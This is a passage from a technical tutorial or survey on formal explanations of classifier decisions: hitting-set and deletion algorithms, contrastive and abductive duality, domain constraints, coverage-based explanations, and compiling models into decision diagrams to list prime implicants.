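| 1 | the empty set | nothing | {a, b, c, d, e} |
| 2 | {a} | a | {b, c, d, e} |
| 3 | {b} | b | {a, c, d, e} |
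| 4 | {c} | c | {a, b, d, e} |
| 5 | {d} | d | {a, b, c, e} |
| 6 | {e} | e | {a, b, c, d} |
| 7 | {a, b} | no counterexample | |

After six queries, no single literal hits every set on the list, so the algorithm moves on to pairs, all ten of which do. If it had broken ties differently, it could have tried the nine other pairs first and used 16 queries in total.

The list is also a certificate that no shorter explanation exists. To check it, we run the classifier on the counterexamples, confirm that each prediction is negative, and confirm that no single literal hits all the sets. These checks don't require a solver or trust in the program that produced the list. We still need a solver to prove that {a, b} is enough.

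Even if the program runs out of time, no explanation is shorter than the latest candidate. This lower limit never falls as the list grows. A run of the deletion algorithm gives an upper limit on the length of a smallest explanation. If the two limits are equal, the explanation from the deletion algorithm is a smallest one.

The same algorithm can give features different weights and find the explanation with the lowest total weight instead of the shortest one. This helps with the loan applicant who is employed, male and a property owner, and whose two explanations have two literals each. An auditor who wants to know whether sex can play a part could give it a weight of 0.9 and every other feature a weight of 1. The algorithm must then return employment plus sex.

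### Better counterexamples

The sets in the table are large, so each one rules out very few candidates. We can shrink a set by changing features in the counterexample back to their original values, one at a time, as long as the prediction still differs from the original. In the first counterexample, all five features are false. Changing b, d and e back to true leaves the prediction negative and shrinks the set from {a, b, c, d, e} to {a, c}.

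With sets shrunk in this way, the search takes three to six queries, depending on how ties are broken and not counting the work of shrinking. In the shortest run, the empty set fails and the search adds {a, c}, then {a} fails and the search adds {b, d}, and then {a, b} passes. The certificate is also easier to read: {a, c} and {b, d} have no literal in common, so every explanation needs at least two literals.

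On larger problems, the benefit may be modest. Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva tested a version of their algorithm that partly shrinks each set and starts with up to 100 sets already on the list. It solved 719 of the 1,642 abduction problems within half an hour each, while the basic version solved 705. They found that the algorithm spent most of its time looking for smallest hitting sets rather than checking candidates.

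Even with perfect shrinking, the algorithm can need a huge number of queries. In the majority vote over 21 features, all true, any 11 features are an explanation. To rule out a set of ten features, the list must contain a set that lies entirely within the other 11. A counterexample must have at least 11 false features to change the outcome, so that set must be all 11. The algorithm must therefore add a separate set for each of the 352,716 ways to choose ten features before it tries its first set of 11. The deletion algorithm finds an explanation of the same length with 21 queries. Because a majority vote is a linear classifier, sorting the gains also finds one, without any queries.

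### Contrastive explanations

A contrastive explanation is a subset-minimal set of features whose values we can change so that the prediction changes. In the five-feature example, changing the prediction requires changing one feature from {a, b} and one from {c, d, e}, so the contrastive explanations are the same six pairs that came from the decision tree.

In *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove that, for any prediction, the abductive explanations are the subset-minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. They derive this from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems, but we can also prove it directly.

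A set of features S guarantees the prediction exactly when no change to the features outside S can alter it. S therefore hits every contrastive explanation, meaning that it shares at least one feature with each. The abductive explanations are the sets that guarantee the prediction but would no longer do so if any feature were dropped. Likewise, changes to the features in a set C can alter the prediction exactly when the features outside C do not guarantee it. No abductive explanation then lies entirely outside C, so C hits every abductive explanation.

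The hitting-set algorithm therefore searches for contrastive explanations. Every set it adds to the list contains a contrastive explanation, and shrinking the set fully leaves exactly one. The algorithm can often stop long before it has found them all, as it did above after finding two of the six.

If a contrastive explanation has a single feature, that feature must appear in every abductive explanation. Greg would not have been admitted to university if he had failed the entrance exam, so both abductive explanations of his admission include his passing it. Alice would have got her loan if she had been male, or if she had owned property, so her only abductive explanation is that she is female and owns no property.

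The same reasoning can show that a prediction has no short explanation. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues trained a boosted tree model to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For one real image of a 6, they found many pixels that could each change the prediction alone. Every abductive explanation of that prediction must include all of these pixels, so even a smallest one is long. Some of the pixels were at the edge of the image, where generated images sometimes had gray pixels that the model had learned to detect.

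Contrastive explanations are generally easier to find. The question "can we change the prediction by changing at most k features?" has only one quantifier, since a single changed input is enough to prove that the answer is yes. Barceló and colleagues show that answering this question is NP-complete for ReLU networks and takes polynomial time for decision trees and linear classifiers.

Duality also gives a way to list all the explanations of a prediction. When a candidate passes, the program reports it, excludes every set that contains it, and continues the search. The program collects the contrastive explanations along the way. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues did this for boosted tree models with 50 trees per class, on six datasets. The following averages per prediction are for three of them:

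| Dataset | Abductive explanations | Features in each | Contrastive explanations | Features in each | Queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 15.8 | 0.1 |
| Recidivism | 16.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 2.6 | 157.4 | 1.0 |
| German credit | 59.2 | 7.5 | 66.8 | 3.6 | 748.2 | 16.9 |

For models of this size, we can list all the explanations and pick the shortest, though this took 193 seconds for the slowest prediction in the German credit data. The hitting-set algorithm would normally stop much earlier because it needs to find only one explanation.

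### Measuring the extra cost

Ignatiev and colleagues also ran the hitting-set algorithm on the 12 small tabular datasets they had used to test deletion. They gave each method 1,800 seconds to explain every sample in a dataset. The deletion algorithm finished on all 12 with a mixed-integer solver. The hitting-set algorithm finished on nine and failed on the other three (australian, auto and backache) with both kinds of solver.

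The time limit applied to a whole dataset, so a failure does not mean that individual explanations could not be computed. The limit allowed an average of about 11 seconds per sample for the smallest dataset (164 samples) and less than three seconds for the largest (691 samples).

The published averages overstate how much shorter smallest explanations are than subset-minimal ones. Subset-minimal explanations contained 60.5% of the features on average and smallest explanations 52.6%, but the first figure covers 12 datasets and the second only nine. The three missing datasets had fairly long subset-minimal explanations. For the nine datasets that both methods finished, the averages are about 58% and 53%. A smallest explanation had 0.8 fewer features on average.

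The savings and costs varied widely. These are the results with the mixed-integer solver for three of the datasets:

| Dataset | Features | Average length, subset-minimal | Average length, smallest | Average time, subset-minimal | Average time, smallest | Longest time, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| voting | 16 | 4.56 | 3.46 | 0.13 s | 0.25 s | 1.77 s |
| hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 9.39 | 0.06 s | 2.89 s | 22.23 s |
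| cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 7.89 | 0.32 s | 5.14 s | 39.06 s |

On the voting records, the smallest explanations were about a quarter shorter and took twice as long to find. On the hepatitis data, they were two features shorter but took almost 50 times as long. On the cleve data, they were less than one feature shorter and took 16 times as much work.

Ignatiev and colleagues conclude that the overall advantage of smallest explanations "seems questionable". This is fair for a program that has to explain thousands of predictions, and for the digit images, where the search never finished within the time limit. But a bank that has to explain one refusal to one applicant can wait even 39 seconds for a shorter explanation.

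Finding a smallest explanation is also worth the extra computation when the length itself is used as evidence. The length of a subset-minimal explanation depends partly on the order in which facts are deleted, so a difference in length between two models may partly reflect that order. The smallest length depends only on the model and the instance. Showing that a decision cannot be justified with fewer than five facts requires a lower bound, which the hitting-set algorithm provides.

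Where the full search may be too slow, a program can run the deletion algorithm first and use the remaining time for the hitting-set algorithm. The second algorithm can reuse results from the first, because each literal that the deletion algorithm keeps comes with a counterexample. In the run from a to e, these counterexamples give the sets {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, b, e}. If the hitting-set algorithm starts with these sets on its list, its first candidate is {a} or {b}. Each contains one literal of {a, b}, the explanation that deletion missed.

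## Features with many values and inputs that cannot occur

The length of an explanation depends on which statements we accept as literals, and the strength of its guarantee depends on which inputs it has to cover. Neither choice came up in the five-feature example, because all its features are yes/no and every combination of values can occur.

### Literals that allow several values

In the example with two integers from Ignatiev and colleagues, {i1 = 3} is an abductive explanation of the output 1, although "i1 is positive" would already guarantee that output. The explanation is minimal only among those built from statements of the form "feature = value", which we can keep or drop but not weaken. A reader could easily conclude that the specific value 3 matters, rather than just its sign.

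*A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023) allows literals that restrict a feature to a given set of values. The set must contain at least one possible value and leave out at least one. This changes nothing for yes/no features, because the only such sets have a single value.

Their example is a classifier that judges whether a patient is susceptible to a disease. It answers no for everyone under 55. For older patients, the answer depends on weight and blood type:

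| Weight | Blood types that get a yes |
|---|---|
| Overweight | all |
| Underweight | A, B, AB |
| Normal | A, B |

Susan is over 55 and overweight, and has blood type A, so the answer is yes. This answer has two ordinary explanations. One is her age and blood type, and the other is her age and weight. With the richer literals, the first becomes "over 55, with blood type A or B", which shows that the answer would still be yes if she had type B. The second does not change.

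An implicant is now prime only if we can neither delete a literal nor add a value to any of its sets. This complicates the link with explanations. Consider this term:

*over 55; overweight or underweight; blood type A, B or AB*

The term guarantees a yes and is true of Susan, and none of its sets of values can be enlarged without losing the guarantee. Adding type O would include underweight patients who get a no, and adding normal weight would include type AB patients who get a no. So the term is a prime implicant, but it uses three features when two are enough.

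Ji and Darwiche therefore also require that no other term meeting these requirements use only some of the same features. They prove that replacing each set of values in their explanations with the instance's own value for that feature gives exactly the ordinary explanations. An earlier definition by Choi and colleagues (2020) lacks the extra condition and would accept the three-feature term.

The richer explanations can also distinguish classifiers that the ordinary ones cannot. Ji and Darwiche describe a second classifier that gives Susan the same answer, with the same two ordinary explanations, but the first now widens to "blood type A or O" and the second to "overweight or normal weight". This shows that the classifiers disagree about some patients, such as an underweight patient over 55 with type O.

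### Widening an explanation

The algorithm in *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) starts from an ordinary explanation and widens the range of values allowed for one feature at a time. For a feature such as blood type, it tries adding each remaining value and keeps it if the solver still finds no counterexample. For a numeric feature, it raises the upper limit in small steps until the solver finds a counterexample, then lowers the lower limit in the same way. Deleting a literal amounts to allowing its feature every possible value, so this is a finer version of the deletion algorithm.

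For features with finitely many values, the result always meets Ji and Darwiche's definition. No set can grow further, and because the starting explanation was subset-minimal, no smaller group of features would be enough.

Izza and colleagues illustrate the method with the classifier that grades students by the higher of a weighted average and a project mark. One student gets a B with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project. The quiz and project marks are one explanation for this grade. Widening these marks into ranges in steps of 0.2 gives 0 to 6.6 for the quiz and 7 to 8.8 for the project. The exact upper limits are just below 6⅔ and 9. Smaller steps come closer to these limits but need more queries.

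Tree-based models avoid this problem because they only compare each feature with a fixed list of thresholds. In the iris model, the lowest threshold for petal length is 2.45, so the explanation "petal length = 1.4" also holds for every length below 2.45.

Widening also answers part of Labbaf and colleagues' objection to exact values, which cover zero volume. In their small network, with features from 0 to 4 and the first class given by 4·x2 ≤ 6·x1 + 5·x3, one explanation for the input (1, 1, 3) is {x1 = 1, x3 = 3}. The result of widening it depends on which feature we widen first:

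| Widened first | Result | Share of all inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | x1 ≥ 1/6 and x3 ≥ 3 | 24% |
| x3 | x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 2 | 37.5% |

Neither result can grow any further. The rest of the objection stands, because separate ranges still cannot express the trade-off between the features.

As the table shows, widening one feature's range can leave less room to widen another's. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, da Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) proposes two methods for ReLU networks and linear support vector machines. Onestep finds each limit by solving one optimization problem instead of moving in small steps. Twostep also limits the widening of some features at first, to leave room for the others. On 12 datasets, Twostep's explanations covered up to 72.60% more inputs on average than Onestep's, and took 55.65% longer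 to compute.

The time needed to widen an explanation varies a lot between datasets. Izza and colleagues tested their method on random forests of 100 trees, trained on 38 datasets. Producing a widened explanation took about seven seconds on average, and less than a second for roughly half the datasets. For one dataset it took 144 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for an ordinary explanation.

### Leaving out impossible inputs

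A guarantee over every combination of feature values also covers combinations that cannot occur, such as a pregnant man. Some impossible combinations come from the encoding. If a program represents blood type with four yes/no variables, one for each type, most settings of those variables cannot describe any patient.

Let D be a formula that is true of the possible inputs and false of the others. In the five-feature example, suppose D is the rule "a implies b". This excludes the eight inputs in which a is true and b is false. We can treat them in three ways when we explain the positive prediction for the instance with all features true:

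| Treatment of impossible inputs | Formula | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Treat them like any others | F → y | {a, b} and {c, d, e} |
| Leave them out | (D and F) → y | {a} and {c, d, e} |
| Count them as negative | F → (D and y) | {a, b} and {b, c, d, e} |

If we leave out the impossible inputs, {a} is enough, because D makes b true whenever a is true, and then h1 and y are true as well. If we count them as negative, {c, d, e} is no longer enough, because the free features a and b could take the impossible combination, which is now a counterexample. Only fixing b at true prevents this. These two treatments agree on every input that can occur, but the first shortens an explanation and the second lengthens one.

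We can exclude impossible inputs without a new algorithm by adding D to the constraints in F, which here means adding the clause "¬a or b". The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) counts this as an advantage of mathematical programming, because it makes such requirements explicit and checkable. F already has to include the ranges of a network's inputs, which are constraints of the same kind.

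The instance must satisfy D. Suppose D contains the rule "a implies b", but a is true and b is false in the input. The set {a, ¬b} then contradicts D, so the solver finds no counterexample to it for any prediction. We must therefore now check abduction's consistency condition, which previously held automatically.

Gorji and Rubin (2022) prove in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints* that leaving out impossible inputs never makes the shortest explanation longer. They treat the classifier as a partial function, which has no value for an impossible input. A term is an implicant of such a function if it covers no negative input. Every explanation that ignores D contains one that takes D into account (Theorem 1). This holds because a set that guarantees the prediction for all inputs also guarantees it for the possible ones, so the deletion algorithm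 can start from that set.

Taking D into account can make explanations much shorter. Suppose a classifier outputs yes only when all of its n features are true. If D requires the other features to be true whenever the first is, the explanation for a yes shrinks from n literals to one.

Gorji and Rubin measured the effect on records of 6,945 patients with head injuries. They trained a decision tree to predict each patient's condition after six months, using one yes/no variable for each category of a feature. D required exactly one of each feature's variables to be true. About 5% of the inputs they examined had no explanation with fewer than three literals. Among these, taking D into account reduced the share whose shortest explanation had five literals from 44% to 7%, and raised the share whose shortest had three from 27% to 56%.

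For one patient, ignoring D gave only one explanation, which had four literals: not in age band 6, not in age band 7, motor category 5 and pupil category 1. Taking D into account added a shorter explanation that replaced the first two literals with "in age band 1". Counting impossible inputs as negative instead gave a single long explanation, which listed the patient's category for every many-valued feature and ruled out all the other categories.

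### Preferring explanations that cover more inputs

D can also introduce explanations that look perverse. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a majority vote over a, b and c. In the instance, a and b are true and c is false, so the result is positive, and the only ordinary explanation is {a, b}. Suppose that whenever c is false, a and b are both true. Then {¬c} is an explanation, even though a false c counts against a positive result.

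Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, deal with such cases by comparing coverage, the set of possible inputs that match an explanation. A coverage-based explanation is a set of the instance's literals with two properties:

- It guarantees the prediction for every possible input that matches it.
- No other set with that property covers all the same possible inputs and at least one more.

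In the majority vote, {a} and {b} are now explanations as well, and each covers three possible inputs. Because {¬c} covers only the instance itself, which {a} also covers, it is discarded.

Cooper and Amgoud prefer wider coverage because a narrow explanation may merely reflect a dependency between features. In one of their examples, a classifier uses only its last feature. Suppose there are 21 yes/no features, and the last is true exactly when at least ten of the others are. If all 21 are true, any ten of the first 20 guarantee the prediction, which gives 184,756 explanations made of features the classifier does not use. The last feature alone covers every input these explanations cover, so it is the only coverage-based explanation.

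A coverage-based explanation is not always the shortest. For the patient with the head injury, Gorji and Rubin saw no basis for choosing between the explanation with three literals and the one with four. The longer one has greater coverage, because it applies to age bands 1 to 5, while the shorter one applies only to band 1. If literals can allow several values, the longer explanation's two literals about age become one, and both explanations have three literals.

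Different sets can also have the same coverage. In the five-feature example with the rule "a implies b", {a} and {a, b} cover the same eight inputs, so both are coverage-based. Cooper and Amgoud therefore define a minimal version, which discards {a, b}, and a preferred version, which also keeps only one minimal set when several have the same coverage. Every version keeps {c, d, e}, because it covers two possible inputs that {a} does not.

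If two features always agree, we cannot use coverage to determine which one the classifier uses. Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's sex, and another entry on the form always matches it. An explanation that cites sex and one that cites the other entry instead then have equal coverage, so the preferred version may keep the one with the harmless-looking entry. An auditor who wants to know what the model does with each feature should leave the rule that the two entries match out of D.

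These explanations are also harder to find, because a better explanation need not be a subset of the current one, so the deletion algorithm can miss it. In another of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a classifier outputs yes for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. For a pregnant woman, the algorithm could delete "woman" and stop at "pregnant". It would then miss the more general explanation "woman", which cannot be reached from "pregnant" by deletion.

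To confirm that a set is coverage-based, we must show that *every* rival set fails, either because *there is* a counterexample to it or because it does not cover more. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this problem is complete for Π₂ᵖ, the counterpart of Σ₂ᵖ in which "for every" comes before "there is". Their algorithm starts with any set that guarantees the prediction and replaces it with a better one until none exists. For n features, it has to solve this hard problem at most n times. Finding a minimal version takes another 2n calls to a SAT solver.

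They also offer a method that needs much less computation because it checks only the inputs in a sample, such as a dataset. It takes polynomial time and works even when nobody can write the model as a formula, but its guarantee holds only for the sample. Explanations of different predictions can also contradict each other. If the sample contains no platypus, "it feeds its young milk" might explain why a mouse is a mammal and "it lays eggs" why an eagle is not, yet a platypus does both.

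### Constraints that may be wrong

Yu and colleagues object that explanations which must hold for every combination of values become needlessly long, because the solver has to rule out counterexamples that would never appear in practice. To avoid this, they extract rules from the training data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the person is married", and use them as D. These are the average lengths of the smallest explanations in some of their tests:

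| Dataset | Model | Abductive, without rules | Abductive, with rules | Contrastive, without rules | Contrastive, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Decision list | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Adult (income) | Binarized neural network | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| Recidivism | Decision list | 9.51 | 5.58 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| Lending | Boosted trees | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |

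Abductive explanations become substantially shorter, except where they were already short. Contrastive explanations grow because some of the changes they relied on are impossible. Yu and colleagues prove that every contrastive explanation under D contains one computed without D. Without the rules, a program might report that changing someone's marital status would change the prediction, even though the new status is incompatible with the rest of the record.

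The rules also affect how we judge methods that offer no guarantee, such as Anchors. Between 7% and 24% of its explanations were correct without the rules, depending on the type of model, and between 70% and 74% were correct with them. If the rules are right, most of the counterexamples to Anchors were inputs that could not occur.

But a shorter explanation is only as reliable as D. In the five-feature example, {a} is supposed to guarantee a positive prediction, but an input in which only a is true would get a negative one if it occurred. Gorji and Rubin assume that constraints have no exceptions. This is safe for rules that follow from the encoding or from the meaning of the features, but a pattern in past data may not hold for the next applicant.

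Yu and colleagues extracted around 2,000 rules per dataset. The rules fit the training data perfectly, and on average each held for about 99% of the test records. At those averages, a new record would violate about 18 rules, though the failures may be concentrated in a few unusual records. Under one rule in their worked example, a man recorded as "not in family" must be separated. This rule fits the six records in their illustration, but it would exclude every man who lives alone and has never married.

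Their safeguard is to report which rules an explanation depends on. Once the program has an explanation, it finds these rules by running the deletion algorithm on D's rules instead of on literals. For the explanation {a}, the program would report the rule "a implies b", and someone who knows the data could then judge whether it is always true.

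## Compiling a model to obtain all its explanations

The methods so far explain one prediction at a time by sending entailment queries to a solver. A program can instead compile the classifier's whole input-output function once into a decision diagram or similar circuit, then use that circuit to explain any prediction. This makes it practical to ask about all the explanations of a prediction, not just one.

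Darwiche and Hirth give an example in which one explanation is not enough. A classifier admits applicants who have good grades and either passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her admission has two explanations: grades plus exam, and grades plus hometown. Her grades and exam result are enough to admit her whatever her hometown, but the second explanation proves that hometown matters for someone else. Among women with good grades who failed the exam, the classifier admits only those from rich hometowns. An auditor who saw only the grades-plus-exam explanation would miss this.

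### Decision diagrams

A decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that several branches can lead to the same node. The tree for the five-feature classifier tests c, d and e in two places, once for inputs where a is false and once for inputs where a is true and b is false, so it has eight tests. In a diagram, both branches can lead to the same test of c, so five tests are enough.

An ordered binary decision diagram, or OBDD, tests yes/no features in the same order on every path. The order affects the size. If we test the five features in the order a, c, b, d, e, the diagram needs seven nodes instead of five.

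A set of values guarantees a positive prediction exactly when no path that agrees with those values ends at a negative leaf. Checking this takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, so the deletion algorithm no longer needs a solver.

For a monotone classifier, Shih and colleagues can find a smallest explanation in linear time. To explain a positive prediction, they keep the instance's false features false and look for the positively classified input with the fewest true features. In the five-feature example, only a and b are true in that input, so {a, b} is a smallest explanation. This method does not work for all classifiers. Finding a smallest explanation for a decision tree's prediction is NP-hard, even though a tree is already a kind of decision diagram.

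### Compiling a Bayesian network classifier

A Bayesian network describes how the probabilities of several variables depend on each other. In naive Bayes, the simplest Bayesian classifier, the features are independent of each other once we know the class. Chan and Darwiche showed in 2003 how to compile such a classifier into a decision diagram. Shih and colleagues extended the method to latent-tree classifiers, which can have hidden variables between the class and the features.

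The program adds one feature at a time and merges nodes that would lead to the same decisions. Darwiche illustrates this with the pregnancy classifier, which answers yes if the probability of pregnancy is at least 0.90. That probability is 0.948 after a positive urine test and a negative result on test B, and 0.924 after a negative urine test and a positive result on test B. Only test S remains, and each of its possible results leads to the same answer in both cases. The program therefore merges the two nodes, even though their probabilities differ.

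A naive Bayes classifier with n yes/no features has 2ⁿ possible inputs, but the size of its diagram is at most proportional to 2^(n/2). The classifier for the congressional voting records has 16 features and 65,536 possible inputs, and its diagram has 630 nodes.

Shih and colleagues also prove that compiling a naive Bayes classifier is NP-hard. Suppose each feature raises or lowers the classifier's score by a given whole number. A tie is possible exactly when we can split those numbers into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether we can is NP-complete. With a diagram, we can quickly count the positive inputs and tell from the count whether any input produces a tie.

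A decision tree needs no compilation. For a random forest that takes a majority vote, Darwiche notes that we can easily join the trees' circuits with a circuit that counts votes, but the result may lack the structure that makes explanations fast to compute. If a neural network has yes/no inputs and its units output only 0 or 1, each unit is a small linear classifier, so a program can compile the units separately and connect the results. Darwiche gives an example in which a network of this kind distinguishes the digits 0 and 1 in images of 16 × 16 pixels. For one image of a 0, three white pixels out of 256 guarantee the prediction.

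### Finding every prime implicant

Olivier Coudert and Jean Christophe Madre developed a recursive method in the early 1990s that finds all the prime implicants of a function from its decision diagram. De Colnet and Marquis (2023), in *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits*, state the recursion in terms of plain sets of literals. Choose a variable x, and let f₀ and f₁ be the function f with x set to false and to true. The prime implicants of f are:

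- every prime implicant of "f₀ and f₁"
- ¬x together with any prime implicant of f₀ that is not an implicant of f₁
- x together with any prime implicant of f₁ that is not an implicant of f₀

A term that does not mention x must guarantee f for both values of x, so it must be an implicant of both f₀ and f₁. A term that mentions x is prime only if x is needed, that is, if the rest of the term does not guarantee f when x takes the opposite value.

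For the function "(a and b) or c", splitting on a gives f₀ = c and f₁ = (b or c). Both are true exactly when c is true.

| Function | Its prime implicants | What they contribute to f |
|---|---|---|
| f₀ and f₁ | {c} | {c} |
| f₀ | {c} | nothing, because c also guarantees f₁ |
| f₁ | {b} and {c} | {a, b}, because b does not guarantee f₀; nothing from {c} |

The prime implicants are therefore {c} and {a, b}. The program finds those of "b or c" by applying the same three rules, this time splitting on b.

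To explain a single prediction, Shih and colleagues skip the branch for the value that the instance does not have. If a is true in the instance, the program never looks for terms that contain ¬a. They compared this version with the full recursion on four datasets, averaging over 50 instances each:

| Dataset | Features | Nodes, all prime implicants | Nodes, one instance | Seconds, all | Seconds, one instance |
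|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| votes | 16 | 2,144 | 139 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| spect | 22 | 3,130 | 437 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| msnbc | 16 | 5,086 | 446 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| nltcs | 15 | 432 | 111 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The node counts refer to a second diagram, which represents the set of prime implicants instead of the classifier.

### The complete reason

Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason for a decision as the disjunction of all its explanations. The complete reason for the decision about Greg is that he passed the exam and either had applied before or had work experience. The prime implicants of the complete reason are exactly the explanations.

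A disjunction of prime implicants can have other prime implicants besides the ones it lists. Take a classifier that outputs x if z is true and y if z is false. Its function is "(z and x) or (¬z and y)", which has a third prime implicant, {x, y}. The third one arises because z occurs both with and without a negation. Together, the explanations of a single prediction never contain both a variable and its negation, because all their literals come from the same instance.

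The complete reason is useful because a program can build it without listing the explanations. Darwiche and Hirth first turn each node of the diagram into a small circuit. If a node tests z and leads to μ when z is true and to ν when z is false, the circuit is "(z and μ) or (¬z and ν)". Two further steps produce the complete reason:

- **Consensus.** Add "μ and ν" as another option at every such node. This does not change the function, since the value of z is irrelevant if both branches give a positive result.
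- **Filtering.** Replace every literal that is false of the instance with the constant "false".

Suppose x, y and z are all true in the example above. Consensus adds "x and y", and filtering removes "¬z and y". This leaves "(z and x) or (x and y)", whose prime implicants {x, z} and {x, y} are the two explanations. Without the consensus step, filtering would leave only "z and x" and lose the explanation {x, y}.

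Both steps take time proportional to the size of the circuit, however many explanations there are. For a negative prediction, we start from the circuit for the negated function.

Darwiche and Hirth use this function to argue that the earlier algorithm of Shih and colleagues can miss explanations. They describe the algorithm as based on covers, which are sets of prime implicants that together represent the function. The terms {x, z} and {y, ¬z} form a cover, so a method that looks only for a cover may miss {x, y}. The criticism does not seem to apply to the recursion that Shih and colleagues published, which finds all three terms.

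Darwiche describes a later method that replaces both steps with a single operation. For each literal l of the instance in turn, we replace the formula f with:

*(f with l true) and (l or (f with l false))*

For the literal z, this gives "x and (z or y)", which is the complete reason again. Repeating the operation for x and y changes nothing here. The method takes linear time if the circuit is or-decomposable, meaning that the inputs to each "or" share no variables.

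The complete reason also gives the contrastive explanations, which are its prime implicates. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations (2022)* gives the example of a rejected applicant with two abductive explanations. One is a failed essay and a failed interview. The other is a failed interview, a test score below 1450 and a medium grade average. The failed interview is a prime implicate by itself, so passing the interview would have changed the decision. The other two prime implicates are "a failed essay or a test score below 1450" and "a failed essay or a medium grade average".

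### When there are too many to list

Compilation does not reduce the number of explanations. A majority vote over 21 features has a compact diagram of 121 nodes, one for each possible count of the votes so far (zero to ten in favor and zero to ten against). But if all 21 features are true, the result has 352,716 explanations of 11 features each.

According to de Colnet and Marquis, the number of prime implicants of a function of n variables grows at least in proportion to 3ⁿ/n in the worst case. A function can even have more prime implicants than inputs that make it true.

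A more practical goal is to produce explanations one after another until the user has seen enough. De Colnet and Marquis prove that this is feasible for the prime implicants of a whole function, given a decision-DNNF circuit for it. These circuits generalize OBDDs by also allowing "and" gates whose inputs share no variables. Their algorithm finds k prime implicants in time polynomial in k and the size of the circuit.

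Listing only the explanations of one prediction is apparently harder, although there are fewer of them. De Colnet and Marquis show that a method whose running time is polynomial in the size of the diagram and the number of explanations would settle a long-standing open question about listing minimal hitting sets. Finding one explanation is still easy.

A program can generate many intermediate explanations even when the final result contains only one. Suppose a committee of 21 needs a unanimous vote to pass a motion if x is true and a simple majority if x is false. In the instance being explained, x is true and everyone votes yes. The only explanation is the set of all 21 votes. But a program that first listed the explanations for each value of x would produce 352,716 for the majority case and then discard them all.

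### Storing and filtering prime implicants

A program can store a huge set of prime implicants without listing each one. Coudert and Madre use a diagram with two variables per feature, one for whether the feature occurs in the term and one for whether it is true or false there. The 352,716 explanations of the unanimous vote fit into such a diagram with 252 nodes. A program can count the explanations or find a shortest one in a single pass through the diagram.

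Liem and Dubslaff (2026), in *Implicit Computation of Filtered Prime Implicants*, filter such a set without unpacking it. Earlier tools went through the prime implicants one by one to discard the unwanted ones, which is impractical when there are exponentially many. Given a set of inputs, the new filters can keep:

- terms that match at least one of the inputs
- terms that match all of them
- terms that match no other inputs

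If the set contains only the instance, either of the first two filters keeps exactly the explanations of that instance's prediction. The set can also consist of inputs that satisfy a domain constraint.

One example is an email program with optional signing and encryption. A user who encrypts must choose one of three methods: Caesar, AES or RSA. The program has eight valid configurations, and decryption is slow in those that use AES or RSA. If we also treat impossible configurations as slow, slow decryption has five prime implicants. Two of them, "no basic email function" and "Caesar without encryption", match no valid configuration, so the filter removes them. The remaining three are "AES", "RSA" and "encryption without Caesar". The last covers every valid configuration that the other two cover.

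Liem and Dubslaff have released their software but leave measuring its speed and memory use to future work. Nobody yet knows how much larger a problem it can handle than the one-by-one approach.

### What the voting comparison measures

Shih and colleagues used compilation to find all 30 explanations of the classifier's decision about one Republican. One of the two shortest consists of four yes votes (on freezing physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador, the right to sue under the Superfund law, and crime) and five no votes. Across all the classifier's decisions, the lengths were:

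| Votes in the explanation | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of explanations | 35 | 308 | 143 | 19 | 1 |

Ignatiev and colleagues give explanations for the same Republican that contain three to five votes. They call this result "impressive" and present it as a comparison with the state of the art in logic-based explanation.

But those explanations were for four neural networks, not for the Bayesian classifier. Both methods compute prime implicants of the function they are given, so on the same classifier their explanations would come from the same set. No correct method could explain the Bayesian classifier's decision with fewer than nine votes. If we compiled one of the neural networks and listed its explanations, the list would include the one that Ignatiev and colleagues found.

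The type of minimality cannot account for the difference either. The nine-vote explanations are the smallest possible, while those for the networks are only subset-minimal, so the networks may have even shorter ones. The four networks also differed from one another. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that random choices in training can produce networks that compute different functions.

A classifier with shorter explanations is not necessarily better. One that used only one of the 16 votes would have explanations of length one. To compare the methods, we would have to run both on the same classifier and measure their time and memory use.

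### Larger networks and more than two classes

Shih and colleagues' method handles only Bayesian networks with a simple structure and two classes. The method in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) compiles networks with any structure and any number of classes. It produces a separate formula for each class, in the or-decomposable form that lets the complete reason be computed in linear time.

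Their program saves time by settling some predictions before it has looked at every feature. Let u be the values of the features it has examined, and v the values of the rest. Suppose some hidden variables S separate the two groups, so that once we know S, the remaining features are independent of u and of the class. To compare classes i and j, the program has to determine the sign of this sum over the possible values s of S:

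P(i, u, v) − P(j, u, v) = Σₛ [P(i, u, s) − P(j, u, s)] · P(v | s)

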